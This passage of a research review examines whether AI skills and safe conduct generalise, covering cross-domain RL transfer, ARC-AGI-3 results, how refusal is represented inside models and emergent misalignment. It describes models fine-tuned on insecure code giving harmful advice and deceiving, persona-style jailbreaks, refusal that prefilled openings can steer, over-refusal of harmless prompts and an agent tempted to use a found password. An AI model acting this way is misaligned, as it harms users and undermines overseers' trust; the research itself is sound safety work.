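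Guru-7B, the version trained on all six domains, scored 39.4 per cent on Zebra Puzzle. Three models of the same size that other teams had trained with RL, mostly on mathematics and science, scored 1 per cent or less. The best of the three beat Guru-7B on MATH500, by 87.0 to 77.3 per cent. On two benchmarks outside Guru's six domains, Guru-7B scored slightly lower than the best of the three, while the 32-billion-weight Guru beat its rivals on one and matched them on the other. Broad training therefore improved the smaller model's skills in the domains it covered but did little for its other skills.

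Specialising in one skill can also weaken another. When Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model on harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 per cent after training on a mixture of difficulties. But it scored 73.1 per cent on HumanEval, a test of simple programming, compared with 82.3 per cent after the mixed training. If a single core served both skills, the harder problems should have improved programming too, unless the training also damaged something else that programming needs.

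The two studies' results are compatible, since Huan and colleagues found their most convincing gains in science and programming, where Cheng and colleagues also found that transfer comes easily. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) points out that both studies trained models on single domains without letting them call tools, such as a program that runs code. Many people, however, now use models with such tools. Both studies also trained only models with at most 32 billion weights, so their results may understate how much transfer occurs in larger models.

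### Predicting orbits without learning Newton's laws

Good predictions don't prove that a model has learned the principle behind them. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of planets from geometric patterns, but unlike Newton's laws, those patterns did not apply to other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's laws or only patterns that predict orbits, like Kepler's.

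They tested its inductive bias, meaning the kind of answer a learner tends toward when it has too few examples to settle the matter. Their simplest case shows how the test works. A counter starts at the left end of a line with five positions, and each symbol in a sequence moves it right, moves it left or leaves it where it is. A network first learns to predict the next symbol in long sequences. Then the researchers do the following:

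1. They assign 0 or 1 at random to each of the five positions.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on a small set of sequences, each labelled with the number of the position where the counter ends up.
3. They have the copy label sequences it has not seen.
4. They repeat this many times, with a fresh copy and new random numbers each time.
5. They compare the labels across all the copies.

The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both leave the counter at the second position, so a network that tracks positions should give them the same label in every copy, whatever the random numbers were. It should also tend to give different labels to sequences that end in different positions. Both checks are necessary because a network that always outputs 0 would pass the first.

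A transformer scored 0.48 for treating equal positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no information. Yet its top prediction for the next symbol was always legal. An LSTM, an older kind of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92, so the failure depends partly on the network's design. On the board game Othello, a transformer trained on millions of games scored 0.70 and 0.62, and one without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves had apparently not given the network a picture of the board that it could use for new tasks.

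Vafa and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse different boards that had the same legal moves. Training had rewarded the networks for tracking only as much of the board as they needed to predict legal moves. Networks that did better on the test of inductive bias were also better at learning new tasks about the board.

For the orbits, the researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then repeated the test with 100 small datasets, each labelled with a simple function of variables in Newton's laws (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). The network often gave similar answers for very different systems and different answers for very similar ones.

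They also fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not include distance. When the researchers trained a model directly on the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

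This is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law well, but the five formulas do not show that the network had learned five rules. A program that fits formulas to poor predictions will probably return a different odd formula each time, whether or not the network follows any rule. The task may also have been unfair, because a planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun. A network given only positions can therefore learn little about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's law. The counter and Othello experiments don't have this weakness, because the sequence of moves fully determines the position.

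All these networks learned from one narrow kind of data, which should produce heuristics according to the earlier count of bits. The orbit study therefore does not show what happens when a model learns physics alongside programming and law.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 tests large commercial models on tasks that should be new to them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which also produced the visual puzzles that Cheng and colleagues used, released it in March 2026. The tasks are turn-based games without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the controls, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. Scores compare the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline, so they are not simply the share of games completed.

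ARC Prize's revised paper on ARC-AGI-3 puts the best score at the benchmark's release at 0.50 per cent. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7 per cent in September. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the foundation's December results for the small news site Paktechstan, gives 81.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These figures come from the foundation's Standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. It works the same way for every company's models, and each model selects which notes to carry forward. An alternative, the Provider Adapter, also preserves a model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines Faisal's figures with those in *Results*, ARC Prize's public list of scores.

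| Model | Standard harness | Best score with any harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

A lack of memory had also held back earlier models. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games when the harness stopped discarding its reasoning after each move and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the same games. The very low scores in March therefore partly measured how well models played without their usual memory. But the added memory can't explain the rise from 0.50 to 81.2 per cent, since neither score came from a harness that had it.

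### General ability or practice at such games

Before scores on the ARC tests rose, François Chollet, who devised them, said that rapid improvement would represent real progress toward AGI (Semafor, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*). Because he said this in advance, sceptics cannot fairly dismiss the results just because models now do well.

The way GPT-6 Astra played also suggests that it did more than recall memorised answers. It kept notes in its own shorthand about where objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. A model trying moves at random would have needed many more. ARC Prize also keeps the games for its main score private, so models cannot have learned the solutions from the internet.

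A developer can still train a model on similar games. The foundation has published 25 of its own, and a company could generate thousands more. Models already seemed familiar with the older puzzles, which the test software presents as grids of numbers. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report on its previous competition, models used the right colours for the numbers although nobody had told them which colour each number stood for. That would suggest the puzzles were well represented in their training data.

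Progress on those puzzles did not carry over reliably to the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the harder set of puzzles, but 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 games with the Standard harness. Inkling 2 Small, released by Thinking Machines in November, scored 81.7 and 2.55 per cent. A single core for abstract reasoning should have produced a smaller gap. But the games also require exploration and a long memory, and a model that lacks either may fail even if it reasons well.

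People can also build skill at the games into the harness. The Decoder reported a test in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness that researchers had designed by hand, scored 97.1 per cent on a game the researchers knew and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one, where the rules they had written for the first game were useless. More flexible tools do better. ARC Prize (2026) described how the research group Tufa Labs won an early stage of the foundation's competition with a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem, writing code, running it and checking the result. Tufa Labs went on to win the final contest with 72.56 per cent. Programming is evidently useful in unfamiliar games, but Tufa Labs' engineers chose and built that approach for this benchmark.

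The scores alone don't show how much of the rise came from practice, because that depends on what the companies included in training. Gains from practice would still matter, because a model that has played thousands of games may have learned to experiment, write down what it finds and revise its plan, which is useful well beyond the games it practised on. ARC Prize says that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI.

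### Coverage instead of a core

Broad competence may come from how much the training data covers. Epoch AI quotes the writer Steve Newman, who asks how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", that is, by making sure that most tasks resemble something in training. This fits the "contingent" explanation of why benchmark scores rise together. Under that explanation, capabilities could keep improving across the board as long as companies can pay for the data and computing power.

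Coverage can look very much like generality. Suppose that training in any one domain prepares a model for 1 per cent of the tasks people might give it, and that the domains are independent of each other. After training in *n* domains, the chance that a new task falls within reach of at least one of them is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

That is about 10 per cent for 10 domains, 63 per cent for 100 and 95 per cent for 300. People who gave the 300-domain model ordinary tasks would find it competent almost everywhere, although its 300 skills share no common ability. Only tasks far from all 300 domains would reveal this, and such tasks are rare in ordinary use.

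To separate the two explanations, researchers could train copies of a model on 1, 10, 100 and 300 domains with the same total computing power, then test them on a domain unlike any of these. If competence depends on coverage, scores on that distant domain should stay low no matter how many domains the model trains on. If training builds a core, scores should rise with the number of training domains, and the model should need fewer examples to learn the distant one. Researchers would need the full pretraining data to confirm that the distant domain was new to the model, so only developers could run the experiment, unless the model's data were openly published. Cheng and colleagues trained on either one domain or all six. Repeating their experiment with each domain left out in turn would be a small version of this test.

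Their results so far favour coverage as the explanation for logic, simulation and tables, at least in models of that size. The progress on ARC-AGI-3 is the best reason to doubt that this holds for the largest models. A new benchmark would be most informative in its first weeks, before developers can train for it. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. A high score at release, with adequate memory, would be hard to explain by coverage. A low score followed by a quick rise would leave both explanations open.

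How far skills transfer also affects how an AI would fail. If an AI is skilled only at the kinds of tasks its training covered, a situation unlike anything in training should undermine its competence as well as its good conduct, leaving it less able to pursue a bad aim. Soares's scenario requires skills that still work in such situations. Training on many tasks could still produce those skills if it also teaches a model to work out the rules of a new task.

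## How refusal training is represented inside models

Researchers have studied how refusal works inside models more closely than any other safe behaviour. Refusal is easy to recognise because most models decline harmful requests in a few stock phrases. It also provides most of the evidence from inside models that alignment is a patchwork. Much of that evidence shows that safety training changes only a small part of what a model does, or that its effects depend on only a small part of the network. Whether this makes refusal shallow depends partly on whether the same tests give different results for capabilities.

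### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that alignment training is shallow goes back to *LIMA* (2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. On this view, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which format to use when it talks to people, so a small number of examples should be enough to align it. *LIMA* fine-tuned a pretrained model on 1,000 prompts on varied subjects, with answers all in the style of a helpful assistant, and this was enough to make it follow instructions well.

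"Alignment" here meant turning a text predictor into an assistant, so the hypothesis was as much about skills as about safety. Critics replied that on many tasks a model keeps improving with far more fine-tuning, which it should not do if the ability was already there. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace the dispute to vague terms and propose a measurement. They define the complexity of a task *T* as the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches a given score *δ*:

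*C*(*T*, *δ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P*) ≥ *δ* }.

The shortest program that performs a task may be much shorter if it can use a pretrained model. The difference in length measures how much information the model already contains about the task. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so researchers looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit on the shortest length.

The experiments covered mathematics problems, translation and instruction following, using three models with 3 to 32 billion weights. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program produced strong performance. Getting the best results from a model that had only been pretrained could take a program of megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced that size by several orders of magnitude.

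None of the three tasks concerns safety, and mathematics and translation are clearly skills, so needing only a small addition to a pretrained model isn't a sign of a patchwork. The earlier count of bits suggests that the addition can be small because pretraining has already supplied most of what the task needs.

### How far refusal extends into a reply

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a reply safety training changes the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens. Their measure at position *k* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

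*D*ₖ = Σ *p*(*w*) log [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)],

where *p*(*w*) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to token *w*, *q*(*w*) is the probability from the base model, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Both models have read the same request and the same first *k* − 1 tokens of an answer. The divergence is zero if they agree exactly.

Suppose, for simplicity, that only two tokens are possible. At the start of the reply, the trained model gives the token that begins a refusal a probability of 0.96, and the base model gives it 0.10. The KL divergence of the trained model from the base model, using natural logarithms, is then 2.05. If the trained model gives a later token 0.60 and the base model gives it 0.55, the divergence at that position is 0.005.

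Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer prepared in advance, to compare Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. In both pairs, the two models' next-token predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of the answer than over later ones. The safety-trained Llama began its refusals with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and the safety-trained Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

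The opening words of a reply largely determined whether a model gave a harmful answer. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for the base Llama model and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for the base Gemma model. Both models had learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training only had to make them start one.

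*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains why training would take this shortcut. In ordinary fine-tuning, the pressure to raise a token's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives it, so a token at 0.05 receives a pressure of 0.95 and a token at 0.98 receives 0.02. The paper proves that training hardly changes the later part of a refusal if the base model is almost certain how the refusal continues. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but only to around 0.5. That leaves considerable pressure on later tokens, so the proof covers a more extreme case than the one measured in these models, as the researchers acknowledge.

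Another reason, Qi and colleagues point out, is that people rarely write training examples in which a reply starts to comply and then refuses. In RL, a model that always opens with a refusal also never starts to comply, so the grader cannot penalise it for failing to stop. When the researchers added examples of late refusals to the training data, the divergence extended further into the reply. The shallowness therefore came at least partly from what the training covered, and developers could reduce it.

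Newer methods that train a model to reason about a request before answering also produce a different pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) found that the divergence at each position, averaged over many examples, stayed high throughout the reasoning and the answer on a safety dataset. It stayed very low on a general dataset, which suggests that the training did not just change the model's style everywhere.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) found that models with and without the safety training diverged across the passage in which the model assesses the request. The divergence peaked around the token that announces the decision, then gradually disappeared. Yet both models differed sharply from the original base model from the first token onward, because they delay their answer while the base model starts answering immediately. Researchers can therefore get opposite impressions of how deep the training goes, depending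 on which model they use for comparison.

A decision that appears in one token can also depend on a lot of computation. When a model is asked whether 221 is prime and correctly replies "No", the first token gives the answer, but the model may have had to find that 221 is 13 × 17. The divergence shows where in the text a model's behaviour changed, but gives little information about how the model reached its decision.

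### Recognising harm and declining

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls refusal, and other researchers often assumed that the same direction represents harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that Llama2-Chat-7B, Llama3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B represent the two separately. They recorded each model's activity at the last token of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers that chat software adds.

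The most useful cases were the models' mistakes: harmful requests they accepted and harmless requests they refused. For each mistake, the researchers calculated

*s* = cos(*h*, *μ*ᵣ) − cos(*h*, *μ*ₐ).

Here *h* is the model's activity, *μ*ᵣ is its average activity on harmful requests it refused, *μ*ₐ is its average activity on harmless requests it accepted, and the cosine measures how closely two patterns align. A positive *s* means the activity looks more like the model's activity on harmful requests it refused.

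At the end of the request, harmful requests that the models later accepted mostly had positive scores, and harmless requests that they later refused had negative ones, so the activity there mainly reflected whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, the pattern reversed, and the activity mainly reflected whether the model was about to refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then changed the models' internal activity to test what each direction does. They gave the models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and asked whether the request could cause harm, to which the models normally answer no. Strengthening the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while strengthening the refusal direction still produced "No". The two directions therefore differ in their effects on the models' answers as well as in plots of their activity.

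The harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did. This suggests that the model has several ways of recognising harm that lead to one shared way of refusing, rather than a separate habit of refusing for each forbidden subject. A patchwork could still exist in how the model recognises harm, or in the connection between recognition and refusal. That connection failed for the harmful requests the model accepted, since its activity indicated harm but it answered anyway.

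Refusal also shares components with behaviour unrelated to harm. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) reports that the neurons that matter for safety overlap strongly with those that matter for helpfulness, and much less with those for other trained preferences. When the researchers copied the activity of the shared neurons from a safety-trained model into a helpfulness-trained one, harmfulness scores fell by 8.3 to 12.9 points across three models, and helpfulness scores fell by 1.1 to 3.5. Safety and helpfulness apparently depend on different activity in some of the same neurons, which makes it harder to describe refusal as a separate piece added to the network.

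### Concentration in a few parts

Several studies have found that refusal depends heavily on a small share of a network. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites one that traces safety in Llama models to 50 attention heads, and another, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, which found that about 5 per cent of neurons account for more than 90 per cent of the causal effect on safety.

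Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, looked for the weights responsible for refusal by copying parts of a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models, one with 28 layers per model and the other with 32. They tested only requests that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered, so copying nothing would produce no refusals and copying everything should produce a refusal every time. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 on three sets of harmful requests.

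| Safety-trained model | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | Attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | MLP | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | Attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| saferlhf_ultra_sft | MLP | 21 | 4 | 17 |

Copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. But the MLPs in both designs contain several times as many weights as the attention layers, so part of the difference may come from copying more of the network. Zong and colleagues also divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that increased refusals most. Layers 8 to 11 were chosen first in all six searches.

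In five of the six searches, however, adding another block from the safety-trained model sometimes reduced the number of refusals. A block's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the network, so no map can assign each block a fixed share of refusal. Copying all of RealSafe's MLPs restored proper refusals but also made the other model refuse 11 of 30 harmless requests.

### Whether the training method changes the concentration

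Most of these studies examined finished models, so they could not show whether the concentration comes from safety training in general or from a particular method. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in September 2026 by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B in three ways. Plain fine-tuning taught the models to copy suitable answers. Reasoning-augmented fine-tuning added an explanation of why each request was safe or harmful. ORPO, a preference method, trained them on a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

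The researchers used activation patching on 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts to measure the causal effect of individual parts of the model on refusal. In the table, positive numbers mean that a part promotes refusal, and negative numbers mean that it suppresses it.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | One attention head in layer 30 dominates (−0.33) | MLP in layer 31 dominates (+0.90) | Spread over many MLPs |
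| Gemma-2-9B | Even across parts (+0.24 to +0.47) | MLPs in layers 39 (−0.44) and 37 (+0.25) | Even across parts (+0.24 to +0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B | MLPs in the top layers | MLP in layer 31 (−0.36) | MLP in layer 32 (+0.48) |

The training method changed where refusal is represented, but not in the same way in every model. Training with reasoning made the most consistent difference. In all three models, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced refusal directions more similar to each other than to the one produced by training with reasoning. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal direction was strongest in the middle layers after plain fine-tuning or ORPO, but strengthened gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

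Nguyen and colleagues conclude that training with reasoning distributes refusal more widely. But in their patching results, the same training left Llama with one MLP whose effect was 0.90, the largest single effect they report. A direction can build up gradually over many layers and still depend on one part near the end, so a claim that refusal is "concentrated" is vague unless it states how concentration is measured.

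Spreading refusal out also did not make the models better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. The two Gemma versions with evenly spread refusal wrongly refused 36.0 and 31.6 per cent of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The version trained with reasoning, whose effects were less evenly spread, wrongly refused only 0.8 per cent, and it still complied with far fewer harmful requests than the base model.

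The comparison has some weaknesses. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so its data covered 11,179 prompts instead of the 20,000 used for the other methods. The study also left out RL in which the model learns from outputs it generates during training, which developers now use heavily. Between two runs with identical settings, one Gemma version changed from refusing to complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts, so small differences in the measured effects may be noise.

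### Localised skills and sparse training

Finding that safety behaviour depends on a small part of a model would be evidence of a patchwork only if skills were spread more widely, and research on the circuits for skills has found little sign that they are. Arithmetic in Llama3-8B needed only about 1.5 per cent of the neurons in the later MLP blocks. This is a smaller share than the 5 per cent reported for safety, though the studies used different models and methods.

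The weight changes from training do not separate skills from conduct either. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compares published models before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. RL here includes training on people's preferences between answers.

| Model after training | What the training targeted | Method | Weights unchanged |
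|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Preferences | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | Preferences | DPO | 95.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | Preferences | KTO | 81.2% |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Mathematics | GRPO | 68.5% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | Mathematics | PPO | 80.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reasoning | GRPO | 86.0% |

Sparse weight changes do not necessarily mean that a model's learning was shallow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason through large-scale RL, yet 86 per cent of its weights stayed the same, a share similar to that of the smaller Tulu model after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparse changes mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write, which can happen whether the model is learning a skill or a safe behaviour.

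The changed weights were also spread over nearly every part of every layer. In four models, the changes had on average more than 99 per cent of the highest possible rank, so a few simple patterns could not summarise them. Yet training only this small share of weights was enough for the task. Another copy trained this way scored 72.2 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 69.8 per cent for the fully trained model.

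In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against drawing general conclusions from research on refusal mechanisms. They accept that refusal can depend on particular directions or layers in particular models, but argue that this does not justify a general distinction between "deep" and "shallow" alignment. They also limit causal claims to studies that deliberately change the supposed cause. To show that concentrated refusal fails sooner in new situations, researchers would have to vary the concentration while keeping the model and data the same. Nguyen and colleagues come close, but their method of changing the concentration also changed what the models learned from each example.

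### Testing a skill and refusal in the same way

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, applied the same test to both skills and refusal. They took the base versions of Llama 2 and trained only the last layer to imitate the finished chat model. This layer turns the network's final activity into scores for the next token, so any gain must come from choosing different words based on the same internal activity.

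| Test | Model | Base | Base with adjusted last layer | Chat model | Share of the change recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, correct | 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 53% |
| School mathematics, correct | 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 62% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% | 67% |
| AdvBench, harmful answers | 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
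| AdvBench, harmful answers | 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

This supports the claim that refusal is more superficial than mathematics, at least in these two models. But more than half of the gain in mathematics came from the last layer. In one example, copying the chat model's orderly steps helped the adjusted model work out three costs correctly, but it then added them up wrongly.

The tests also make different demands, since a refusal takes only one decision and a stock phrase, while a mathematics problem takes several steps that must all be correct. AdvBench, like HarmBench, contains only harmful requests, so a model can score well on it just by refusing readily. The adjusted models answered mathematics questions, so they did not refuse everything, but harmless requests that look dangerous would have been a better test of whether they refuse too much.

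To compare refusal with a skill fairly, researchers could train some copies of one base model to refuse and others to perform the skill, using the same method, number of examples and computing power. The skill should end in a quick decision, such as whether a short program contains an error. Researchers could then apply the same measures to every copy: the divergence at each position, the gain from changing only the last layer, the parts that cause the behaviour and the share of weights that changed. They would need several base models and repeated training runs, because Nguyen and colleagues found large differences between models. They would also need a mixture of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, and an equally difficult mixture of examples for the skill.

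An experiment comparing refusal with a similar skill could show whether refusal is more localised. Researchers would then need to test both in unfamiliar situations to see whether the more localised behaviour fails first. Without those tests, even a clear structural difference would not show whether it affects how well good conduct generalises.

### What refusal leaves out

A model can often settle whether to refuse before it writes anything, because the request is complete, the choice is nearly always between helping and declining, and a familiar opening leads to a suitable ending. An opening phrase cannot make the rest of an answer honest, because a false statement can come anywhere in a long answer, and whether it is dishonest depends on what the model represents as true. The scores that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed also give little reason to treat honesty and refusal as the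 same thing.

Showing restraint and staying within authorised scope are even less like refusal. An agent repairing a program might find a password to a system outside its task. Recognising harmful requests would not help, because the user's request was harmless. The agent has to keep track, over many steps, of what the user allowed, and give up a shortcut that would help it finish. Soares and Yudkowsky worry most about this kind of conflict between safe behaviour and a goal. To study it, researchers would have to compare models at the points in a long task where finishing the job and respecting its limits require different actions.

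## Broad character traits and emergent misalignment

Refusal could depend on a small part of a network even if much of the model's other behaviour has a common source. The best evidence for a common source is emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour.

### From insecure code to advice about boredom

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, give the fullest account of an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant replies with code that has a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time.

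The researchers then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Another model scored each answer for harm and for coherence. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. When a user said they were bored, the fine-tuned model suggested looking through the medicine cabinet for expired pills that might make them woozy. It told a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. It was also more willing to deceive and did worse than the control models on TruthfulQA and MACHIAVELLI.

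The rate was close to zero for weaker models, about 5 per cent for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and about 50 per cent for the newer GPT-4.1.

Betley and colleagues compared these models with three kinds of control:

- models trained on secure answers to the same coding tasks
- models trained to stop refusing harmful requests
- models trained on the same insecure code, but with a user who asks for it, for example to teach a class on security

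None of the controls became misaligned in a similar way. The last control used the same assistant code, so Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intention the code implies as well as on the code itself.

If safe conduct were a patchwork of independent patterns, this training should have changed how the model writes code but not its advice to bored people. The patchwork view could still be right if any fine-tuning disturbs the network and damages many patterns at once. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes an explanation of this type, in which narrow fine-tuning erodes the alignment that developers had added. But the secure-code models had the same amount of training on the same requests, and they still behaved well elsewhere.

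Erosion also doesn't explain why the effect appears in models that had no alignment training. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on the insecure code. The fine-tuned model answered every question with code, so they placed each question inside a small web program and looked for misaligned content beyond the security flaws. They found such content at a high rate, but found almost none when the base model was fine-tuned on secure code instead.

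Not all safe behaviour changed together, however. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while the models trained to stop refusing complied with such requests but did not become broadly malicious. Refusal must therefore be at least partly separate from whatever the insecure code changed. This fits the benchmark results in which strictness about refusing was almost unrelated to truthfulness, and it suggests that safe behaviour depends on a few broad components rather than one core or hundreds of separate heuristics.

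### Features of a misaligned character

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, examined GPT-4o's internals to find what the training had changed. They first showed that training on data other than code could also cause emergent misalignment. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and trained copies of the model on wrong answers. Every set of bad advice produced broad misalignment, while the matching sets of good advice did not.

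To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of a very large number. They trained it on text from GPT-4o's pretraining, then followed these steps:

1. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning, using questions that tend to reveal misalignment.
2. They kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen the most.
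3. They added each feature's direction to the activity of the original model, to see whether it became misaligned, and subtracted it from the misaligned models, to see whether they improved.
4. They looked at the texts that activated the features with the largest effects.

Of the ten remaining features, the strongest was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts meant to get around a model's rules by giving it a character to play. Wang and colleagues call this the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including one for satirical bad advice.

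Testing 1,000 features and keeping the best ten will tend to find some that affect the score. It is more impressive that the same features worked in models trained on different subjects. The rise in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many personas in pretraining, some of them bad. In their account, fine-tuning on wrong medical answers strengthens a bad persona because this makes those answers more likely, which reduces the loss. The same persona also affects answers on unrelated topics, so the model becomes more likely to give harmful answers about robbing banks, for example.

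In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for texts linked to these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the characters come from pretraining, although a text that activates a feature did not necessarily create it.

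The ten features affect behavior in different ways. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. Models trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, and models trained on bad advice more often gave harmful advice. No fine-tuned model's behavior exactly matched the effect of any single feature. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that prompting a model to play an evil character gives a different pattern, and treats this as a challenge to the idea of a general switch to an evil persona.

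### Computing a direction and testing it

Researchers can also find a direction for a trait without a sparse autoencoder. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which they extract automatically from a plain-language description of a trait. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the essential step is to subtract a model's average activity on one group of responses from its average activity on another. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes such vectors for evil, sycophancy and the tendency to make things up. The same vector responds when a prompt asks for the trait and when fine-tuning instils it. The vector for evil also breaks down into narrower features, such as those for insults and psychological manipulation, which are active on pretraining texts about those subjects.

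Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, tested a direction of this kind thoroughly in models from the Qwen2.5 family. They collected misaligned and aligned responses and calculated

*v* = average activity on misaligned responses − average activity on aligned responses.

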